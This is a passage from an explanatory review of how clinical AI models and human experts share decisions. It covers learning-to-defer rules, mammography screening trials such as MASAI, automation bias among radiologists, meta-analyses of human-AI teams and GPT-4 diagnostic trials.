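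This gain is larger than the one in the study of children, and the test setting differed much more from the training setting. But on the American data, the researchers compared the final system with the original forest, not with the 389 rules, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the clinicians and how much from the statistical selection of rules.

### When the experts are wrong

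The clinicians in the Boston study also made mistakes. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 who were otherwise in fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high blood levels of urea or bilirubin, which are signs of kidney and liver trouble. A method that gives less weight to disputed rules will lose good information in these cases. Trusting the clinicians more when they agree with one another doesn't protect against this, and can make it worse, because people with the same training may share the same misconception.

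Researchers need to investigate a disagreement between experts and data before deciding which is right. The data may be wrong, which is why Gennatas and colleagues asked the database's managers how they had recorded consciousness scores. A hidden factor may also explain the disagreement, and researchers can look for one by splitting the patients into groups, as they did with breathing tubes. If the pattern survives both checks and recurs in new patients, the experts are probably mistaken. For the children on ventilators, the pattern did not recur, and the clinicians were closer to the truth.

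Gennatas and colleagues recommend choosing λ, the weight on the experts' opinion, by trying different values on separate data, ideally from another institution. A random part of the original dataset has the same recording errors and hidden factors as the rest, so with enough data the best value there will be zero, even if the experts are right. With separate data, researchers can set λ by how much the experts' opinion improves predictions for patients whose records do not share the original faults.

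Patient outcomes can also be a misleading check on expert judgment. Sylolypavan and colleagues could compare the consultants' labels with which patients survived, but the same check would have counted against the doctors who said that asthma was dangerous, because the asthma patients survived. Past outcomes reflect the care that patients received, and a model that guides care will change that care. The most direct test of whether the experts' corrections help patients is to use the corrected model in live care and compare the results with ordinary care. All three studies of expert-augmented models used past records, so they show modest gains in prediction but not whether patients benefit.

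## Deciding which cases the model leaves to the expert

A model will still make mistakes however well experts correct it, and it will make more of them on some cases than on others. So will experts, though not always on the same cases. Someone therefore has to decide which cases an expert sees, and there are three common ways to do this.

In full review, the expert looks at every case and treats the model's output as advice. In selective prediction, the model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an expert, which is called deferral. In learning to defer, software uses past cases to estimate how often the model and the expert each make mistakes on each kind of case, then sends each new case to whichever will probably do better.

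Selective prediction does not account for how good the expert is. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of misreading a blurred X-ray. Selective prediction would probably send the image to a radiologist. That is a mistake if the radiologist has a 35% chance of misreading it, and in that case learning to defer would leave the image with the model.

Breast screening programmes have tried several variants. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes software that replaces one of the usual two radiologists, with another radiologist settling any disagreement. In other studies the software cleared the lowest-risk examinations by itself, from 20% to 70% of them. Some systems also recalled the women with the highest scores automatically, so radiologists read only the middle group.

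### The deferral rule

For a given case, let m be the probability that the model gets it wrong and e the probability that the expert does. Let C be the cost of an error and T the cost of the expert's time. The system should pass the case on when

m × C > e × C + T

Subtracting e × C and dividing by C gives

m − e > T / C

The expert must outperform the model by enough to justify the time the consultation takes. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) expresses the expert's side in the same way, as a penalty for each error plus a fixed penalty for the consultation. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, each side of the rule needs the expected loss from both kinds of error instead of a single C.

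Suppose a hospital has 800 routine cases and 200 hard ones. The model errs on 2% of the routine cases and the expert on 8%, perhaps because the expert reads so many of them. The model errs on 30% of the hard cases and the expert on 15%.

| Who decides | Errors on routine cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| The expert decides everything | 64 | 30 | 94 |
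| The model takes the routine cases, the expert the hard ones | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| The same, but the model wrongly keeps half the hard cases | 16 | 45 | 61 |
| The expert gets 200 cases picked at random | 26 | 54 | 80 |

Splitting the cases perfectly between the model and the expert results in 30 fewer errors than using the model alone, and takes only a fifth of the expert's caseload. Half of that gain disappears if the model keeps half the hard cases. Sending the expert 200 random cases is worse than not using the expert at all, so the benefit depends entirely on choosing the right cases.

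The rule also gives the most that the expert's time can cost and still be worthwhile. Sending a hard case to the expert prevents 0.15 errors on average, so the review is worthwhile if it costs less than 15% of what an error costs. Sending a routine case to the expert adds 0.06 errors on average, so the model should decide it even if the expert's time is free.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

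Nobody knows m and e for a new patient, so software has to estimate them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed a way to learn the model and the deferral rule together. The training data contain both the correct answer and the expert's decision for each past case. The model chooses among the usual answers plus an extra one, "defer", and divides a total weight of 1 among them. Training then makes this loss as small as possible:

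loss = −log(weight on the correct answer) − E × log(weight on "defer")

E is 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 if not, so training increases the weight on "defer" in the kinds of case that the expert usually gets right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the weights on the possible answers and on "defer" become proportional to the probabilities that each answer is correct and that the expert is right.

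In one of the hard cases above, the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the expert has an 85% chance. The probabilities of all the possible answers add up to 1, so adding the expert's 0.85 gives a total of 1.85. Dividing by that total gives the best answer a weight of 0.70 / 1.85, or 0.38, and "defer" a weight of 0.85 / 1.85, or 0.46. The case goes to the expert because "defer" has the larger weight. In a routine case, where the chances are 98% and 92%, the best answer gets 0.98 / 1.92, or 0.51, and "defer" gets 0.92 / 1.92, or 0.48, so the model answers it.

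This method needs a correct answer that does not come from the expert. If the label is the doctor's own diagnosis, the doctor is never wrong in the training data, and the software learns to defer every case to the doctor. Many hospital records have this problem.

The mathematics of learning to defer has advanced much further than its testing. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first paper to evaluate the method on real medical images with human expert annotations, six years after Mozannar and Sontag's paper. It used Collab-CXR, a public set of chest X-rays, to compare two versions. In the common two-stage version, developers train a model and then a separate deferral rule. This did worse than a new version that can also show the radiologist the model's advice when it defers a case. The new version beat a baseline of 92.3%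 accuracy per label, and the result held on two other X-ray datasets. Collab-CXR is only moderately large, and the study did not test either version in live care.

### The MASAI trial

A large randomised trial has tested a much cruder rule. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, software selected which mammograms would get a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading.

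The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The developers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but only 7.2% got a 10. When the software failed to process an examination, which happened in under 1% of cases, two radiologists read it as usual. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone.

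Radiologists could see the score. At scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, after first reading the images without them. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, hoping that low scores would prevent some false alarms and high scores would prevent some misses.

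Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the screening results for the whole trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). They made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. The number of false positives, women whom radiologists called back for tests but who did not have cancer, was similar, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

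The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is an 18% increase, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20%, so the result narrowly meets their standard for "no worse". It does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although the university's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases".

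Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338 / (338 + 82). It does not measure how much the extra detection helped. The AI group had 420 cancers and the control group 355, even though random assignment should have made the true numbers about equal. Chance may account for some of the difference. The rest must be cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round, which are useful to find earlier, or cancers that would never have caused harm, so detecting them had no benefit.

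The types of cancer found give some support to both explanations. Radiologists in the AI group found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group, and they found no more of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel takes the many small cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but harmless cancers would often look the same, and results from the next screening round would be a better test.

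MASAI also cannot separate the effect of the deferral rule from that of the scores and marks. Dropping the second reading explains nearly all the saved work, but it is unlikely to explain why radiologists found more cancers, because two readers find about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one does, according to a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite. The scores and marks probably more than made up for the missing reader. Experienced radiologists did most of the readings, all at one centre and with one brand of mammography machine.

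### Whether confidence marks the hard cases

Any such rule depends on the model's score to find the cases where an expert is useful. Lång and colleagues broke down the cancers found among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. They also suggest that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, which makes it possible to estimate how much reading it took to find each cancer:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer | Time for one reader |
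|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,080 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | about 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | about 17 minutes |

The second reader should read the examinations with the highest scores. Even at a score of 10, most women did not have cancer, so the right answer was most in doubt for these examinations. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but in the full trial they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision.

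The low-risk row is less certain than it looks, because it includes only cancers that a radiologist found, and the radiologist already knew the score was low. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software version in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. More expert reading would have caught only some of the interval cancers that scored lower. In other studies that Lång and colleagues cite, about 20% to 30% of interval cancers were highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

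It is more dangerous for the model to be confident and wrong. The pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowered the risk of death would have classed many asthma patients as low-risk. A doctor reviewing every case could have objected, but under selective prediction the model would have decided those cases alone. Poor calibration and distribution shift can also make a model confidently wrong. A hospital can check for such errors by sending experts a random sample of the cases the model would otherwise keep, which takes some time but does not depend on the model's confidence.

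### Whether experts stay as accurate

The worked example assumes that the expert still errs on 15% of the hard cases once the model handles the routine ones. That figure would normally come from a period when the expert saw both kinds. If the expert's error rate on hard cases rose to 25%, the split would produce 66 errors, still fewer than the model's 76. At 30%, the split would produce as many errors as the model alone, and the hospital would also have to pay for the expert's time.

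It is hard to predict whether the error rate will rise or fall. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) argues that reading mostly normal images may make radiologists more likely to miss abnormalities, in which case removing the normal ones could help. But reading only difficult cases all day is tiring, and experts who rarely see normal cases may start to find disease too readily. Over longer periods, they may also lose skill.

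MASAI does not settle this, because a radiologist still read nearly every mammogram. The Spanish trial AITIC comes closer. Its software cleared low-risk examinations without any human reading, which left radiologists about a third of the examinations, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), their workload fell by 63.6% and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the recall rate rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers had planned to accept.

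The radiologists did not become worse at finding cancer when they saw only the riskier examinations. Detected cancers and recalls rose by about the same percentage, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same and false alarms increased. Radiologists may have recalled more women because they expected more cancer or because the software's advice influenced them. The increases occurred in ordinary digital mammography but not in tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, so the mix of cases is probably not the whole explanation.

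Theoretical work mostly assumes that the problem does not arise. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis does not cover changes in expert behaviour, limits on experts' availability or missing labels. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses changes in expert behaviour. A hospital can also measure these changes directly by regularly comparing experts' decisions on deferred cases with later test results.

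### Whether there are enough experts

Many programmes want deferral because experts are scarce, but the rule works only if an expert is free whenever a case needs one. If the expert in the worked example has time for only 100 of the 200 hard cases, the total is 61 errors, the same as when the model wrongly keeps half of them. An expert with limited time should get the cases with the highest m − e. A hospital that ranks cases by the model's uncertainty alone may use up the expert's time on cases that nobody can get right.

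Demand for experts can also jump. If a hospital changes its scanners and the model becomes unsure about most of the new images, the queue will grow just when the experts' help matters most. In MASAI, the fallback of ordinary double reading handled fewer than one examination in a hundred. Double reading would have been much harder to staff if the software had failed for a whole week, especially if the programme had already cut its number of radiologists. A specialist who is available at noon may also be asleep when a patient arrives at 3 a.m. In an emergency, T should include the harm of waiting for an answer.

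### Software that clears mammograms alone

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. In *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, Constantin (2026) describes the certification as the first of its kind in breast screening. It covers only organised screening of the general population, not women with symptoms or women having further tests. At least one radiologist must read every examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal.

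The certification also relied on a monitoring system. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the system sets a separate cut-off for each site, then tracks changes in mammography equipment and daily performance indicators. MedTech Dive reports that the system helped Vara meet the European Union AI Act's requirement for continuous human oversight. People therefore oversee the software's performance at each site, but no radiologist reads the mammograms it clears. Vara acknowledges that some screening guidelines do not yet permit this use, so certification alone doesn't allow every programme to adopt it.

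The evidence is less direct than the certificate might suggest. Constantin points out that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the software. Vara cites seven years of monitoring in real screening programmes, but while radiologists were still reading the mammograms, they could have limited the harm from the software's mistakes. AITIC is closer to what the certificate allows, and its results are encouraging on detection but less so on recalls.

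If no radiologist had read the examinations with scores from 1 to 7 in MASAI, the AI group in the safety analysis would have needed about 30,000 fewer readings out of 46,345. Screening would have missed up to six of the 244 cancers it found. Whether one earlier diagnosis is worth 100 hours of a radiologist's time depends on what else the radiologist would do with those hours.

Radiologists can also use information that is not in the image. Among women with scores from 1 to 9 in that analysis, 114 of the 440 recalls came from symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. If people no longer read low-risk mammograms, a programme needs another way to notice those reports and send the women to a doctor.

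## How experts combine a model's advice with their own judgement

When a case does reach an expert along with a model's advice, the expert has to decide how far to follow it. For a yes-or-no decision there are four possible results:

| | Expert follows the advice | Expert rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct override |

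Over-reliance, also known as automation bias, means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. An override is any decision against the advice, so it can correct an error or introduce one.

Suppose a model gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor rejects 10 of the 80 right recommendations, an under-reliance rate of 12.5%, and follows 12 of the 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 60%. The doctor makes 22 errors, two more than the model would have made alone, because 10 of the doctor's 18 overrides were mistakes. If all errors are equally serious, an expert improves on the model only when more than half of the overrides are right.

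As models improve, it gets harder for a doctor's overrides to do more good than harm. If the model were right in 95 of 100 cases and the doctor still rejected one in eight of its correct recommendations, the doctor would make about 12 bad overrides and at most 5 good ones.

To measure reliance on advice, researchers need to know roughly what the expert would have decided alone, since a doctor who would have made the same decision anyway has not relied on the advice. They also often include deliberately wrong advice, because a good model makes too few errors to study. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, 45 eye doctors judged the presence and severity of glaucoma in 120 photographs. At least a week later, they judged the same photographs with AI advice, which the researchers had made wrong in 30% of cases. Accuracy rose from 48.4% without advice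 to 59.6% with it. With advice, accuracy was 63.9% when the advice was right and 47.9% when it was wrong.

Following every recommendation would have given the right answer for 70 of every 100 photographs. The doctors got about 25 of those 70 wrong by departing from right advice, and got about 14 of the other 30 right despite wrong advice. Over-reliance seems to have been a fairly small problem, because the doctors were about as accurate with wrong advice as they had been with none, though seeing the photographs a second time may have helped them a little. Under-reliance lowered their accuracy more, although doctors who noticed that three in ten recommendations were wrong had some reason to be wary.

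### Counting the same evidence twice

An expert can also misuse good advice by giving it the wrong weight. Suppose 10% of patients on a ward have sepsis, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. One patient has vital signs that are four times as common in people with sepsis as in people without it, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%.

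Then a model that used only the same vital signs sends an alert. The alert contains no new information, so the probability is still 31%. But an expert who treats it as an independent second opinion multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%.

If the model had used a blood test that the expert hadn't seen, and the test was as informative as the vital signs and independent of them, 64% would be correct. The expert therefore needs to know how much of the model's evidence is new. Usually only part of it is, and the score alone doesn't show how much.

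*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses people who always double-count the information they share with a model. Advice makes them better off only if the value of its new information exceeds the loss from misusing it. When the overlap is small, even a mediocre model helps. When it is moderate, a strong model helps but a weak one makes them worse off. When it is large, the advice never helps, and as the model improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the expert alone to the model alone.

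### The experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professionals do make this mistake. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw a model's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The model, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

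Most of the radiologists read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read 50 patients first without the predictions and then with them. In these last two groups, the researchers could see how one radiologist's estimate for the same patient changed. No definitive test exists for most of the diseases, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

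The model's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own unaided estimates raised the AUC to 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked. But when the radiologists combined the predictions with their own judgement, their accuracy did not improve on average, although their estimates moved about 18% closer to the model's. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

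The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped radiologists when the model gave a disease a very low probability and hurt them when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not, on average, do worse with more of it.

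To explain the pattern, the researchers fitted this formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the model's output) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

For an ideal reader, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio covers only what the output adds to the reader's own evidence. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the output as entirely separate evidence. They therefore double-counted the shared evidence and gave the model too little weight.

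These two errors do not reliably cancel. With those weights, the expert in the sepsis example would estimate about 41% regardless of the model's evidence. The correct estimate is 31% if the model's advice only repeated the information in the vital signs, and 64% if it drew on an equally informative blood test.

Double counting can even push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, a radiologist sees a worrying shadow and estimates a 60% chance of disease, and the model predicts 30%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will raise the estimate, because 30% is well above the base rate. But the model analysed the same shadow and predicted only 30%, which is usually a reason to lower the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with it than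 without it, although correct updating would have lowered them.

The formula rests on several assumptions, but the finding that the predictions didn't help on average comes directly from the random assignment. Laziness is unlikely to explain the result, because the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the scans in hospital. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on belief updating, also found that people gave AI advice too little weight.

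Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the model's predictions with their own judgement better, most cases should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the predictions. This is a form of deferral. The model they used, CheXpert, is old and cannot read a clinical history. A current model that can read one would probably be more accurate, but it would also use more of the same evidence as the radiologist.

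Radiologists may behave differently with real patients than in experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used AI in live care to look for blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreement with the software fell sharply at first and then levelled off. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped questioning it, and agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which.

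### A wrong belief about the training data

An expert who never double-counts can still be misled. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data received minimal treatment, a heavy treatment might extend this patient's life, but if they received the heaviest treatment, the same prediction is a reason to choose palliative care.

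The paper simulates a perfectly rational doctor. In the first step, the doctor uses the prediction to update beliefs about past patients and about how well the treatment works. In the second, the doctor uses those beliefs to choose a dose. Survival in months follows this rule, apart from some random variation:

survival = 12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose

The true effect is one month per unit of dose. The doctor chooses between 10 and 20 units, and gives 20 if they expect the extra 10 to add more than five months. In the past, a patient weighing 80 kilograms would have received about 12 units, so the model predicts 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months.

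In a simplified example of how this goes wrong, the doctor correctly believes that each unit adds a month, but is wrongly certain that past patients received 30 units. The doctor therefore expects the model to predict 34 months. It predicts 16, so the doctor concludes that 30 units added only 12 months, or 0.4 months each. At that rate, another 10 units would add only four months, so the doctor gives the lower dose and the patient loses ten months of life. Without the model, the doctor would have kept the correct belief and given the higher dose.

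In the simulations, the doctor was unsure about both the past doses and the treatment's effect, and revised both beliefs. Some wrong beliefs about past doses still led to worse outcomes than having no model. When the doctor was wrong only about how well the treatment worked, the prediction corrected the error and patients did better.

These results come from a simulation with simple linear relationships and a single prediction, and nobody has measured how often real doctors hold such beliefs. Still, neither better reasoning nor better calibration would help the simulated doctor, because the doctor already reasons perfectly and the prediction was accurate for patients treated in the old way. The doctor needs to know how the training patients were treated. With the pneumonia model, that would mean knowing that asthma patients had gone straight to intensive care.

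### Wrong labels and 223 physicians

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice a bad model once they saw how their patients fared. In two online experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. A supposed AI system had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but these labels were meaningless. After each decision to treat or not, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

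| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Share treated, "high" and "low" sensitivity | 89% and 56% | 78% and 37% |
| Rated effectiveness out of 100, "high" and "low" | 69.5 and 51 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians who followed the labels missed some of the evidence. A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, which is too few to show what happens without the drug. But in the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and both groups recovered at about the same rate, so physicians had the information they needed to doubt the labels.

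The gap between the two ratings is good evidence of over-reliance. The physicians' belief that a useless drug worked is weaker evidence, because no group worked without labels. People tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and these physicians overrated it even for patients whom the AI had marked as unlikely to benefit. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification can be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. That reasonably justifies the physicians' first few decisions but does little to justify their ratings after 60 patients.

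These physicians trusted worthless labels, while Agarwal's radiologists gave a good model too little weight. The most likely reason is that the radiologists could read the X-ray themselves, while the physicians had only the label and their results. If so, experts rely on a model most when they are least able to check it. Explanations may not solve this. In an experiment with 257 medical students, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right but lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

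### Averages across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

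Combining people with an AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on the reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. None of the experiments tested this directly, but it is consistent with the fact that overriding an AI improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the AI in the cases they override.

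Many of the participants were students or online workers, so the averages may not apply to specialists. The comparison is also demanding because it uses whichever performer turned out to be better, and a hospital often doesn't know in advance whether that will be its doctors or its model. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, too few to say whether that is better.

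Those experiments mostly predate modern language models. The same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026). AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the numbers are probably wrong. But the pattern matches the earlier analysis, even though the two share almost no studies. Experiments that split the work between people and AI had better results this time, but they may have differed in other ways.

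### The GPT-4 trials

In medicine, the best-known example of the gap is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses the physician considered, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

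The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

Every surviving transcript shows that the physicians used the chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists possible reasons why they gained so little from it, including that they wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. The trial tested none of these reasons. Interviews in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) may help explain the result. The researchers watched 12 clinicians work on complex cases. The clinicians typed in plenty of detail, then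 scanned the answer for a single point that confirmed their view and moved on. They engaged more when the researchers gave the model the role of a specialist who needed a formal clinical note.

GPT-4's own score deserves some caution because it comes from three runs on six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. The marking scheme also rewarded written reasoning, which a chatbot routinely produces but a doctor in a hurry may skip.

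A later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 physicians on deciding what to do for a patient rather than on diagnosis. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 helped this time, raising physicians' scores by 6.5 percentage points, though they took about two minutes longer per case. Rahdari and colleagues note that GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. Doctors can therefore benefit from a model's advice, but in this trial their own judgement added nothing measurable to it.

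### The case for letting the model decide

If an expert with a model does worse than the model alone, the obvious suggestion is to let the model decide. A study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, published in *Science* in April 2026, weakened the objection that models do well only on tidy cases written up by doctors. The study used real emergency-department records.

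Researchers compared diagnoses from OpenAI's o1-preview with those of two internal-medicine physicians. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI (Fortune, 2026). According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the comparison covered three points between triage and hospital admission, and the model did better overall. Adam Rodman, a co-author of the study, said that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The model dates from 2024, so the study probably understates what current models can do with the same records.

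The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues support the same conclusion, as does the test of 100 Stanford consultations in which the best language model gave safer advice than generalist physicians. Amin and colleagues predict from their theory that if models keep improving and people do not get better at using them, the model alone will eventually perform best, regardless of how much the model's information overlaps with people's. That condition may not hold, because people might learn. But the doctors who used GPT-4 did no better with it than the model did alone, and a model that is right more often leaves fewer errors for an override to correct.

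### The case for keeping the expert

Experts may know things that the model does not. Among X-rays with similar predictions from CheXpert, radiologists working without the model still gave higher probabilities to the patients who had the disease, so they had noticed something the model missed. Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not justify diagnosis without physician oversight, because clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case. The trial did not test interviewing patients or collecting data.

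A supporter of automation can reply that this justifies having people collect facts, but not letting them make the final decision. A nurse can enter the examination findings, and a language model can read the clinical history that CheXpert could not. The possible gain in AUC was also modest, and the radiologists did not achieve it.

Collecting facts is hard to separate from judging them. A doctor who suspects a clot asks about recent flights and presses on the calf, and neither finding enters the record unless someone thinks to check. A model can generate questions too, but testing it on completed records does not show whether they are the right ones.

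Experts also differ. About 22% of the radiologists were more accurate than CheXpert, and 48% did better with its predictions than without them, so a hospital might keep the experts who improve the results. But these experts are hard to identify. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of their own data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Another study they cite found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically, a skill a hospital could test for and perhaps teach.

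Defenders of the expert also worry about repeated errors. A model with a fault like the asthma rule makes the same mistake for every such patient in every hospital that uses it, whereas a tired doctor might miss one patient's clot. An expert who knows how asthma patients are treated could catch the model's fault, but the physicians who trusted meaningless labels for 60 patients show that hospitals can't count on this. Checking the model's results across many patients may be more reliable than asking each doctor to spot the fault alone.

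### Written records and live care

The evidence on both sides comes mostly from decisions that affected nobody. The emergency patients in the *Science* study had already been treated, and, as Smithsonian Magazine points out, the model worked from written documentation alone. That documentation included the work of staff who had examined the patients and chosen the tests. The comparison involved only two physicians. By the reports' description, neither was an emergency specialist, and Agarwal and colleagues found that doctors doing the same job vary widely. A better diagnosis also helps a patient only if it changes the treatment in time.

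Trials in live care mostly test whether experts do better with a model than without one. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such studies up to May 2026, which found nine, six of them randomised. Care fairly consistently became faster or more thorough; for instance, patients received antibiotics earlier. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised. The only study of a language model, the trial by Goh and colleagues, did not involve treating patients.

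The review excluded systems that work without a clinician, so it cannot show whether clinicians using the model did better or worse than the model would have done alone. The MASAI trial cannot show this either, because the software did not decide alone in either group. Written cases are also a poor guide to how often clinicians will follow advice when they are seeing a patient. A trial in Kenya measured this for a language model.

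A direct test would randomly assign patients to an expert alone, an expert with a model, or a model whose decision stands unless the expert can name a fact it lacked. The third arrangement seems the most promising where the patient's record contains nearly everything relevant and the model has already proved more accurate than the local experts. It keeps the overrides that experts are best placed to make and discourages those based on general doubt. There is no good evidence for removing the expert when nobody has yet examined the patient, because the tests so far began after the examination.

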